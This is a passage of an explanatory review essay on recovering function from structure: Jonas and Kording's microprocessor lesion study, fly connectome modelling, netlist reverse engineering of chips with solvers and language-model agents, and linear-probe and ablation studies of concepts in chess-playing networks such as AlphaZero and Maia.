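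The most successful analysis applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. This method approximates a large table of numbers *X* as the product *WH* of two much smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. It described the transistors' activity over 100,000 time steps as mixtures of six time courses, which Jonas and Kording compared with 25 signals they knew to be important. Two of the six closely followed the two phases of the clock, the regular pulse that keeps the processor's parts in step. Another followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

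This succeeded in recovering meaningful variables from the activity of many parts. But Jonas and Kording chose six time courses because that number was the easiest to interpret, and without the list of known signals they would have had six unlabelled curves. Finding a clock also doesn't show what happens at each tick. In a chess program, the same clock would be equally visible whether the chip was counting material or drawing the board.

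### Was the test fair?

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people at an MIT workshop where Jonas presented the work said they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man and taking the analogy much too far.

One weakness is that the three "behaviours" were only three games starting up, with nobody playing them. The simulator was about a thousand times slower than a real Atari, and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for a player's input. Each game used many functions of the processor at once as it started. Jonas and Kording acknowledge this, and suggest that lesions would have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

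A program that only added pairs of numbers and displayed the sums would have made a better test. If damage to one group of transistors always made the sum wrong by eight, an experimenter might guess that the group handles the fourth binary digit. The size of the error would give information that a blank screen does not. But to design the test, the experimenter must already suspect that the machine adds binary numbers.

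Jonas and Kording themselves say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors have them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that their study had plenty of data but no prior theory of which structures do which jobs. Engineers who reverse-engineer chips have such a theory, and they recover adders and registers from netlists. The experiments are therefore evidence against a particular set of general-purpose methods, used without much knowledge of what to look for, but they do not show that a chip's functions cannot be found in its transistors.

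Brains also differ from processors. Neurons are not simple switches, they typically have far more inputs than transistors, and many more of them work in parallel. Jonas and Kording grant that the parts of a large mammalian brain are much more specialised than those of the 6502, which should make lesions more informative. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that brain damage usually changes behaviour by degrees, whereas a damaged processor tends to either run or crash. He cites experiments on young zebrafish that swim to hold their place in an apparent current. Destroying small groups of neurons that were active during swimming made some fish swim less vigorously, as expected, but destroying an area thought to be important for swimming made fish swim more often.

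The zebrafish researchers also stimulated small groups of neurons directly, which Jonas and Kording did not try on the chip. Benster thinks a similar approach could work on a processor if an experimenter started with the smallest parts. The experimenter would vary the inputs of one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a gate, and then with an adder. The netlist would then show how these pieces fit together. But it is hard to know where one piece ends and the next begins, and, as Benster says, nobody knows whether a brain has such a hierarchy of modules.

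Others have tried to define successful reverse engineering more exactly. Lazebnik's test of fixing the machine is not strict enough on its own, because people can change a system usefully without understanding it. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, argues that biologists can already make such changes by editing genomes. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, add two conditions. The investigator must be able to find the smallest set of changes that gives the system a desired behaviour, and must do so with a short description of the system and only a few trials. The second condition rules out storing a complete simulation and trying everything.

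The lesion study falls well short of this definition because it shows which transistors stop *Pitfall* when disabled, but not what to change to make the processor subtract when it should add. Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no general procedure can solve every reverse-engineering problem of this kind. A particular chip may still be understandable, and they give examples of simple systems for which their standard can be met.

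### What complete wiring diagrams of brains have added

A connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections, is the brain's closest equivalent to a netlist. The first, published nearly 40 years ago, covered the roughly 300 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Since 2017, neuroscientists have mapped far larger nervous systems, including that of the fruit fly, which has about 400 times as many neurons. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, review what researchers have learned from the fruit fly maps.

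*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) went furthest in working out function from wiring. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring came from electron microscope images, which do not show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong a single connection is. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers. They then trained the model to estimate motion in video clips, without giving it any recordings from real flies.

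They trained 50 such models and compared the ten that did best at the task with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some neurons in the fly respond mainly to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The models' median prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types where it was known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect moving edges. Models with the right connections but random values for the unknown numbers predicted the direction of motion poorly, and models trained without detailed wiring also did badly.

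Even with both, the answer was not always unique. One type of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. It did so in one group of the trained models, but preferred downward motion in another and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were almost the same, at 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. Whether the cell preferred up or down depended on two types of neuron that inhibit it from either side. If their preferences for bright and dark were swapped, the preferred direction reversed. Recording from any one of these cell types could therefore show what the others do.

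*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) presents a general theory of when a network's wiring and task determine what its neurons do. A "student" network has the same wiring as a "teacher" network, but its neurons have different properties, and it learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the wiring and task often do not determine what the neurons do. Recording a small subset of the neurons can resolve the ambiguity, and the theory helps to choose which ones to record.

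The 6502's netlist, combined with knowledge of how a transistor works, is enough to predict everything the processor will do with a given program and input. The weights of an artificial neural network are just as complete. A fly's connectome is less complete, because biologists still have to find the strength of each connection, whether it excites or inhibits, and how chemical signals alter it from moment to moment. Kyllmann and Keesey therefore call the connectome necessary but rarely sufficient. Even with all this information, a fly researcher would be roughly where Jonas and Kording started, with a perfect simulation but no description of what it computes.

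Recent successes suggest that starting from a more specific idea gets further than grouping parts by their connections. Grouping the fly's neurons this way, much like clustering the 6502's transistors, has recovered well-studied circuits. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that it remains unclear under what conditions those circuits would carry out distinct computations. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) instead examined the connections of three types of cell called Dm3 and three called TmY. He worked out which patterns of light should excite them and proposed that they detect the orientation of edges, as some cells in other animals' visual systems do. Kyllmann and Keesey report that later recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction for the Dm3 cells.

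Researchers have made similar predictions about movement. Kyllmann and Keesey describe how scientists simulated the fly's nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, and searched the simulation for neurons that could produce rhythms. The scientists predicted that DNb08, a neuron nobody had tested for this role, would drive a group of rhythm-producing cells. When they activated DNb08 with light in real flies, the legs moved rhythmically, in a pattern different from walking.

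## How do engineers recover a chip's functions from its wiring?

Engineers who reverse-engineer chips already know how adders, counters and registers behave, and almost every digital chip contains these components. They use this knowledge to look for stolen designs and for hardware Trojans, which are malicious logic added during design or manufacture.

### From silicon to words

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, describes how engineers get a netlist from a physical chip. They remove the package, usually with acid, and strip the chip layer by layer with etching, polishing or ion beams, photographing each layer with an electron microscope. Software joins the overlapping photographs, stacks the layers and picks out the wires and transistors. Designers build most digital chips from standard cells, ready-made layouts for gates such as NAND, so the software can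 often recognise a whole gate by its shape. Tracing the wires between gates then gives the netlist. Dust or uneven etching can cause errors in the netlist, and because the process destroys the chip, engineers need several copies to get a perfect one. Most published work concerns manufacturing processes introduced between 1999 and 2010.

The netlist contains no names, module boundaries or hierarchy, as *Highway to HAL* (2019) points out in presenting an open-source tool for analysing netlists. The 6502's netlist, for example, doesn't show that the eight wires carrying a running total represent one number. To find such groups of bits, called words, engineers rely on the fact that a chip usually treats all the bits of a word alike. If eight flip-flops (one-bit memories that can change at each tick of the clock) load new values on the same control signal and exchange data with the same neighbours,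 they probably form a register.

Engineers also split the netlist into candidate modules. They may look for groups of gates with many connections to each other and few to other gates, or take all the gates between two known words. *CRESS* (2026) describes this work as exploratory, with no fixed order. Engineers can use a known word to find an adder, or a known adder to work out which wires form a word.

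### Recognising an adder

Suppose a netlist contains these five gates:

```
n1 = p XOR q
n2 = n1 XOR r
n3 = p AND q
n4 = n1 AND r
n5 = n3 OR n4
```

The first problem is to decide which gates to consider together. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, solve it with cuts. A cut of a wire is a set of earlier wires that completely determine its value. One cut of n5 consists of n3 and n4, and in terms of these two wires n5 is just an OR. Another cut consists of p, q and r, which also determine n2:

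| p | q | r | n5 | n2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Together, n5 and n2 form a two-digit binary count of the 1s among the inputs, from 00 to 11. One column of an adder produces the same count from two digits and an incoming carry, so n2 is the sum digit and n5 is the outgoing carry. A program can find the match by comparing these truth tables with a library, trying the inputs in different orders. The nine-NAND version of the same column would match too, because the comparison ignores how the gates are arranged. Subramanyan and colleagues limited cuts to six wires, so no truth table had more than 64 rows. Even so, the average gate had between 15 and 35 cuts.

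A single match could be a coincidence, so the program looks for chains of copies in which the n5 of each is an input of the next. Eight copies in a chain make an eight-bit adder, and the direction of the carry gives the order of the digits. The program found 37 adders and subtractors in a floating-point unit this way. The sum wires of each one belong together, so the program can also identify them as a word. If some setting of the control wires copies a known word to another group of wires, that group is probably a word too.

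### Proving what a module computes

Truth tables soon become too long for whole modules. A 32-bit adder has 64 input bits, and a computer testing a billion combinations per second would take about 585 years to try them all. To avoid this, engineers use formal equivalence checking. They connect the unknown module and a reference adder to the same inputs, and add a wire that is 1 whenever the outputs differ. A program called a solver then searches for inputs that make this wire 1, using logic to rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. If it proves that no such inputs exist, the module adds correctly for every possible input.

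A proof of equivalence is much stronger evidence than a correlation. Suppose somebody has altered the 32-bit adder so that it gives a wrong answer for one pair of numbers. A million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of including that pair, so the adder would almost certainly pass them all, but a solver that completes its search will find the pair. A proof also rules out the possibility that the match is only a correlation produced by a common cause, as probably happened with the 6502 transistors that seemed tuned to brightness.

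Some modules have several functions. For example, a processor's arithmetic unit may add or subtract depending on its control wires. Subramanyan and colleagues therefore had the solver look for a setting of the control wires that makes the module match the reference for all values of the data words. They used this method to identify the arithmetic unit of an 8051 microcontroller, which adds, subtracts, rotates and negates.

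Multiplication is hard for most solvers, but algebra can help. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a half adder, which adds two bits *a* and *b* without an incoming carry. Its sum digit is *a* XOR *b*, which equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab* in ordinary arithmetic. Its carry is *a* AND *b*, or *ab*, and counts double because it belongs to the next column. The total is (*a* + *b* − 2*ab*) + 2*ab* = *a* + *b*. A program can replace small groups of gates with formulas like these to show that the difference between a large netlist and a proposed formula is zero. *RTLREX* also notes that an earlier tool, WolFEx, reported success when its checker ran out of time without finding a counterexample, although a timeout doesn't prove that the formula is correct.

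### Recovering the control logic

Adders and registers handle data, while control logic determines what happens to the data at each clock tick. Engineers describe control logic as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. For example, the control logic of a serial port may wait for a signal, collect eight bits and then indicate that a byte has arrived.

The flip-flops that hold the state usually feed back into themselves, because the next state depends on the present one. Their outputs also tend to control other parts, for example by making a register load. Once engineers have found the likely state flip-flops, a program can start from the reset state, work out the next state for every possible input, and repeat this for each new state until no more appear. This produces a complete state diagram, but an engineer still has to work out what each state means, for example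 that state 3 means "byte received".

Feedback is not always a useful clue. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) analysed a real design on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture. More than 5,000 gates formed a single group in which each could influence all the others, so feedback could not separate the control logic from the rest. The researchers identified the 615 gates of five interfaces by hand.

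### How much of a chip can they recover?

Subramanyan and colleagues tested their programs on eight designs. The programs identified the function of 45 to 93 per cent of the gates. They did best on a 16-bit processor and worse on small designs, which had a larger share of irregular control logic.

They also analysed a system-on-chip with 375,090 gates and similar elements. Removing delays, buffers and other redundant parts left 168,730, and the programs placed 68 per cent of these in identified modules in a little over two hours. The researchers had some help from the datasheet, which listed the chip's seven cores, and they wrote a special algorithm for one structure of more than 12,000 gates that reads the display memory. Many of the other modules had only tens of gates, so placing 68 per cent of the elements in modules falls far short of explaining two thirds of the chip.

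Partial coverage may still be enough for some purposes. The researchers added a Trojan to the 8051 that disabled its arithmetic unit after five XOR instructions in a row. Their programs found an unexpected counter and some logic that could force the unit's output to zero. Together, these would make an analyst suspicious even if the analyst didn't know what the counter counted. But the researchers had planted the Trojan themselves and did not test whether an analyst who knew nothing about it would find it.

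A library can miss a multiplier built in an unusual way. In *GNN-RE*, Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) trained a graph neural network, which operates on items and the connections between them, to recognise such variants. Each gate starts with a list of numbers that describes its surroundings. The network repeatedly combines this list with those of neighbouring gates, then labels the gate as part of an adder, a multiplier, a comparator, control logic or another type of module. On average, it labelled 98.82 per cent of gates correctly.

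This figure is not directly comparable with Subramanyan and colleagues' coverage, because the network's labels are only predictions. Zhao and Shamsi, in *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*, warn that changing a circuit's structure may make such a network less accurate even if the circuit's function stays the same. Engineers can combine the two methods by using the network to suggest candidates and a solver to check them.

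### Language models with a proof checker

In 2026, two teams combined language models with formal checkers to try to recover register-transfer-level (RTL) code. In RTL, designers write operations on whole words, such as `counter + 1`, instead of specifying individual gates.

In RTLREX, the language model chooses which analyses to run, proposes formulas and revises them when a check fails. In tests of one netlist, a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the result, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. The model concluded that the circuit treats the sum as a signed ten-bit number, and its corrected code passed the check. Tang and colleagues report proofs for all 30 netlists from a 2022 contest, including one with 830 input bits that adds 13 products. These circuits have no memory, so RTLREX did not have to recover any state machines.

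Tang and colleagues also gave RTLREX 100 complete truth tables. It produced correct code for all of them, but for 20 it found only formulas for individual bits. Someone with those formulas could calculate every output without knowing what the outputs have in common, much like the scientists in Dennett's fable.

*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) presents LOCA, a system for circuits with memory. LOCA divides a netlist into logic cones, each containing all the gates that determine what a group of related flip-flops will store next. Language models rewrite the cones separately, and a checker accepts only rewrites that it can prove equivalent to the original. A gate-by-gate copy would pass this check, so the researchers count a recovery as successful only if it also removes more than 60 per cent of the netlist's Boolean operators.

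LOCA succeeded at least once for 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with 6 of 21 when the model received the whole netlist. These designs had 43 to 3,375 gates. The largest design that the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and only one of four attempts succeeded. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate subset of Intel's 80386 processor in one of two attempts.

Smaller pieces alone did not explain the improvement. When the researchers cut two of the designs into pieces of similar size without regard to which flip-flops belonged together, the models mostly produced near-copies of the gates. Efe and colleagues also checked whether the models were just reproducing memorised public designs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered a public serial controller from its whole netlist in four of five attempts, but failed all five times after the researchers changed the controller's behaviour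 in four places. LOCA recovered the altered version in all three attempts, even with the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5.

The compact code also seems easier to understand. Haiku correctly answered 44 per cent of questions about a circuit's behaviour when the description was close to the original gates, and 82 to 87 per cent when the description had at least 40 per cent fewer Boolean operators. The experiment used only one circuit and one model.

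### Where the methods fail

Design software often merges the logic of neighbouring modules to save space, as *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) notes, and this can blur the boundaries engineers look for. Even a simple optimisation can hide a pattern. If an adder only ever adds 1, the software can remove the gates for the second number, and the five-gate column disappears. Other functions are not in the library. To recognise the 8051's arithmetic unit, Subramanyan and colleagues first had to learn from the chip's instruction set which operations to look for.

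Designers can also obscure a circuit deliberately. Changes that preserve the circuit's function made no clear difference to LOCA, which succeeded in 35 of 39 attempts on altered versions of three designs. Locking worked better. It adds XOR gates with secret key inputs, so that a wrong key bit inverts a signal. LOCA could produce correct code for the locked circuit, including its key inputs, but could not recover the original design. GPT-6.1-sol guessed the key correctly in 69 of 120 attempts, but an attacker without a working chip could not tell which guesses were right.

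Another defence disguises what each type of gate does, so that an AND might look like an OR. For a design of only 43 gates, 379 possible interpretations remained after the researchers filtered them with random tests. A proof based on a wrong interpretation would apply to a different circuit from the one on the chip.

The computation required grows with the number of gates, and no known method can quickly check whether two circuits are equivalent in every case. Subramanyan and colleagues' search for counters ran out of time on the complete system-on-chip and finished only after they divided the chip into its cores. Modern chips can have billions of transistors. Karadağ and colleagues add that most algorithms assume a netlist without errors, and that nobody has yet automated the whole process. They could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, mainly because most were published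 without code or data.

### What makes chips easier than trained networks

People reuse designs, so a library of a few dozen functions can account for much of a new chip. A chip's signals are digital, so a module either matches a reference exactly or gives a different output for some input. An artificial neuron's activations can take many values, and a proposed concept usually fits them only approximately. Most importantly, someone designed the chip's modules. When an engineer looks for a counter, the original code often contains a line like `counter + 1`. Nobody wrote such a line for a trained network, and its weights may not divide into modules with familiar functions.

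A complete description of a processor's wiring does not show which program it is running. An engineer could identify every register and adder in a 6502 running a chess program, and prove what each one computes, but would find nothing about chess because the instructions that count material are stored in memory. A netlist of Deep Blue's chess chip should show more, such as the circuits for single squares, but not the adjustable weights that set the value of a passed pawn.

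## Which chess concepts can be read from a neural network's activations?

Engineers have a library of standard functions for chips, but nobody has one for trained networks. Chess players, however, have been naming concepts for centuries, and engine programmers have written code that computes many of them. Researchers can use this code to label thousands of positions with, say, the number of passed pawns. They then run a network on the same positions and check whether the number can easily be read from its activations.

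### Linear probes

"Easy to read" usually means that a weighted sum is enough. A linear probe is a small model that predicts a concept from one layer's activations in this way. If the activations are *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, its prediction is

*g* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*

Training the probe changes only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and leaves the network as it was. Suppose the concept is White's lead in material, and *c* is its true value in a position. A common training procedure looks for the weights that minimise

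average of (*g* − *c*)² + λ × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

The first part is the average squared error over the training positions. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small number of activations. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

The usual score for such a probe is *r*², the share of the concept's variance that it predicts. For example, if guessing the average lead every time gives a mean squared error of 8 and the probe's error is 2, *r*² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the king is in check, the probe converts the sum into a probability, and the score depends on how often the more probable answer is right.

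### Controls

A probe can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. If only 4 per cent of positions contain a fork, a probe that always answers "no" is right 96 per cent of the time. Testing on equal numbers of positions with and without forks lowers that probe's score to 50 per cent. A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise its training positions, so researchers score it on positions it was not trained on. They can also train a probe with random numbers in place of the real labels. If it still scores well on new positions, something is wrong with the test.

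The raw input already contains the whole position, so later layers can only make parts of it easier to read. As a control, researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the input and compare its scores with those of probes trained on later layers.

Suppose each side has one bishop, and the concept is whether the two bishops stand on squares of opposite colours. A linear probe on the raw input cannot detect this, because it computes a weighted sum to which each bishop contributes separately. Taking one light and one dark square for each bishop gives four combinations. The sums for the two opposite-colour combinations add up to the same total as the sums for the two same-colour combinations, so no threshold can have both of the first pair above it and both of the second pair below it. If a linear probe succeeds on a later layer, the layers in between have compared the bishops' squares.

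The probe might still be using something that training did not produce. A network with random weights also mixes its inputs, and a few of its thousands of mixtures may happen to help a probe. Probing an untrained network shows how much of the score is due to such chance mixtures.

### When and where concepts appear in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used all of these controls. AlphaZero was a good test case because it learned only by playing itself, so any human concepts in its network could not have come from human games.

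The network has 20 blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and labelled them with the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and with 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as forks and pins. They trained a separate probe for every concept, every block and many stages of AlphaZero's million-step training. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others.

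Probes on the raw input and the untrained network did badly for many of the concepts. Scores often stayed low until about training step 32,000, then rose quickly. Later in training, they typically rose with each block until about the tenth, then levelled off. A longer version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), gives an *r*² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score after ten blocks, from step 64,000 onwards. A second training run produced similar results.

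The gradual climb makes sense for concepts that involve distant pieces, because each step of AlphaZero's network combines information only from neighbouring squares. It takes several blocks for a bishop in one corner to affect the activations for the opposite corner. The probes' accuracy at detecting whether a player could capture the enemy queen rose over the first few blocks. Their accuracy at detecting whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept rising through the whole network. Researchers have since also trained probes to predict later moves of a game.

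Some concepts became harder to decode in later blocks. In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's threats term and its imbalance term (which rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops) peaked in early blocks and then dropped sharply. Probing only the last layer would therefore have missed these concepts. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information in an intermediate calculation and then discards it, or encodes it in a way that a weighted sum cannot recover.

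The penalty on weights also affects the results. The difference between the two sides' piece counts is a weighted sum of AlphaZero's inputs, which mark the square of every piece, so an unrestricted linear probe could read it perfectly from the input. The penalised probes could read it only after training, and did better in later blocks. Training therefore gathered information that was already in the input into a few activations. The same penalty may explain some failures. Many of the concepts with low scores concern pawns, which usually outnumber every other type of piece, so a probe limited to a few activations is at a disadvantage.

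McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output, its evaluation of a position, from a weighted sum of concepts. When they used only piece counts, the weights approached the piece values in chess books after about 128,000 training steps. When they used six of Stockfish's terms, material and space had a detectable weight by step 2,000, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000.

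The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reached similar conclusions from games between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely, while the version from step 32,000, which beat it in all 100 games, evaluated it solidly. He thought the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety. His observations are useful because he based them on the moves rather than the activations. But neither his observations nor the weighted sums show that the activations the probes found caused the moves.

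### When the labels and the network disagree

A probe can be wrong because its label poorly describes what the network computes. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In twelve of these, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through a queen exchange.

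Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to recapture. Stockfish's evaluation counts Black as a queen ahead, which does no harm because Stockfish's search plays out such captures before relying on the evaluation. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to allow for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, but it would explain why the errors were so alike. They found the pattern in the first combination of concept, block and training stage they examined.

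Stockfish's own network differs from the hand-written evaluation in a similar way. Pálsson and Björnsson compared the two in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, using Stockfish 14.1, which contained both. They trained linear probes on the network's input and first hidden layer, using 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero. Every concept was easier to decode from the hidden layer. The probe score for "winnable", the term that scales down endings that are hard to win, was more than four times as high there as on the input, while the score for space barely rose. They did not probe deeper layers, where the network compresses the information further and sends it through one of eight separate paths, chosen by the number of pieces left.

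They also tried to predict the network's output from a weighted sum of the thirteen hand-written terms, and the paper reports an *r*² below 0.5. It divides the explained variance among the terms with Shapley values, which average each term's contribution over all combinations with the others. These contributions should add up to the total *r*², but they come to about 0.75. With either figure, the weighted sum leaves a good deal of the variation in the network's output unexplained.

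King safety contributed 0.019 to the prediction of the network's score, compared with 0.086 for the hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions in which the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, and found that the hand-written king-safety term often exaggerated the danger from a queen or rook that could attack the king at once. The network's scores for these attacks were more realistic. The network also seemed to detect forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the older evaluation needed a search to detect. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network assesses king safety differently and better. A low probe score for king safety may therefore mean only that the network does not compute the programmers' version of it.

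### Chess960

In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, but the rules are otherwise nearly the same as in chess. Memorised openings are therefore useless, but concepts such as control of the centre still apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used Chess960 to test whether the concepts in a network depend on familiar positions.

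The researchers studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster strength without search, but plays Chess960 much worse. Their six concepts included knight outposts, open files and diagonals, and control of the centre. For ordinary chess, they used a published set of 1,500 labelled positions. For Chess960, experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. They trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers.

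Sparse linear probes, the best kind, recognised the six concepts with 77 to 86 per cent accuracy in ordinary positions. On Chess960, the same probes' accuracy fell to between 71 and 77 per cent. It fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts, but only from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent for control of the centre. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 10 to 20 per cent, but its table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe.

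Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. They may be right, but the experiment does not distinguish the network's limitations from the probe's. A probe trained on ordinary chess may rely on activations that go with a concept only in ordinary positions. Training new probes on Chess960 alone does not resolve this, because 240 positions are very few for a layer with 1,024 numbers for each item of input. The most flexible probe, a small neural network, did worst even on ordinary chess, which suggests that a shortage of data limited the results.

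Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85 per cent in layers 2 and 5 to 50–65 per cent in layer 15. The researchers describe the later layers as increasingly "alien". The main text reports no probe on the raw input, so the high scores in the early layers may partly reflect information that was already easy to read from the board. The threats and imbalance terms in AlphaZero showed a similar drop, and in both cases the later layers may have discarded the concept or encoded it in a form that the probes can't read.

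### Decodable but unused

A successful probe is weak evidence that a network uses a concept, partly because the probe can do some of the computation itself. A linear probe cannot compute from the raw board whether two bishops are on opposite colours, but a probe with a few neurons of its own can. If that probe succeeded on a layer, it would show only that the layer still contains the bishops' positions. A simpler probe reduces this risk but misses more of the concepts that the layer represents.

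McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 64 activations, one for each square, mark where the enemy queen can be captured. A probe with a strong penalty might give weight only to the squares where queens are most often in danger. It would then miss a capture on any other square, even though the network had computed it.

A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with the concept. Researchers could check this by changing one concept and keeping everything else the same, but the rules of chess often make this impossible. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving it to safety exposes the king to check. They can change the activations instead of the board, but this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

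Finally, a network may contain a concept without using it, like the engine that keeps a material count only for its display. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human players' moves, including their mistakes. Its input includes the position and the players' ratings, which are grouped into eleven categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Researchers can therefore make the network play better or worse in the same position by changing the ratings, without changing its weights.

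Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but the best move from some higher rating upwards. They trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, after each of the network's two transformer blocks. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and for a typical concept their accuracy varied by about half a percentage point across the ratings. But at the ratings where Maia-2 did not yet predict the best move, 93.7 per cent of its moves did not address the relevant concept, for example by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece.

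The network's design may explain part of this stability. Maia-2 first computes a description of the board that does not depend on the rating, and the transformer blocks then add to it. The information a probe needs could therefore remain available at every rating even if the blocks didn't use it.

The researchers next retrained only the output layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. On held-out positions, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The share still reached 80.0 per cent when they trained the output layer only on activations from the highest rating. An output layer trained for one concept usually did not help with others, so the retraining had not simply produced a better player overall.

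This shows that the low-rated activations contain enough information to choose a much better move. Because the new output layer is itself a kind of linear probe, trained on the right answers, the result doesn't establish that the original network ever uses the information in the same way.

The third experiment gives more direct evidence about whether the network uses the concepts. Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that separates activations into many features, to find the features most closely associated with each concept. They then amplified these features without changing any weights. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they amplified random features. The original network therefore responds to these features when they are strong enough. Probe scores changed by less than one percentage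 point on average, so the difference in play would have been hard to detect from them.

### A concept's location can depend on the setting

The parts of a network found to matter for a concept may matter at only one setting of the network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, a later model that also takes a rating as input. Maia-3 has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman removed one head at a time and measured how much the network's score for a particular move changed, rather than training probes for concepts.

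The typical depth at which attention heads affect the move is the average of the layer numbers, with each layer weighted by the total effect of its heads. For instance, if removing heads changed the score by a total of 3 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 6, the average depth would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. Litman repeated the measurement for 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, using forks that attack the king and queen at once.

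The average depth increased with every step in rating. Over the whole range, it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. These figures come only from positions in which the fork was the network's first choice at every rating, so a switch to a different move can't explain the increase. Litman reports that one head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while heads in later layers became more important as the rating rose.

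Litman credits Tom Griffiths of Princeton University with the opposite prediction, that a more skilled network would compute forks in earlier layers, leaving more layers to use them.

Greater confidence in good moves would not explain the shift, because blunders that lost probability as the rating rose also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Puzzle difficulty also seems to matter little, since the results for checkmates in one, two and three moves overlapped. The shift depended more on what the move does. When Litman altered positions so that the knight gave check without attacking the queen, the shift was 0.40 layers. When the knight attacked the queen without giving check, it was 0.34 layers. The full fork produced a shift of 0.86 layers, more than the sum of the two.

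These shifts are small in a network of eight layers, and removing a head shows that it matters but not what it computes, as with disabling a transistor in the 6502. Still, anyone claiming that "layer 3 handles forks" would have to specify the rating, just as anyone mapping the 6502's adder has to specify the program. Litman's findings are compatible with those on Maia-2, because a concept could be equally easy to decode at every rating while later heads use it more at higher ratings. But the two studies used different models and measurements, so nobody has yet shown that this happens in either model.

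### Concepts without names

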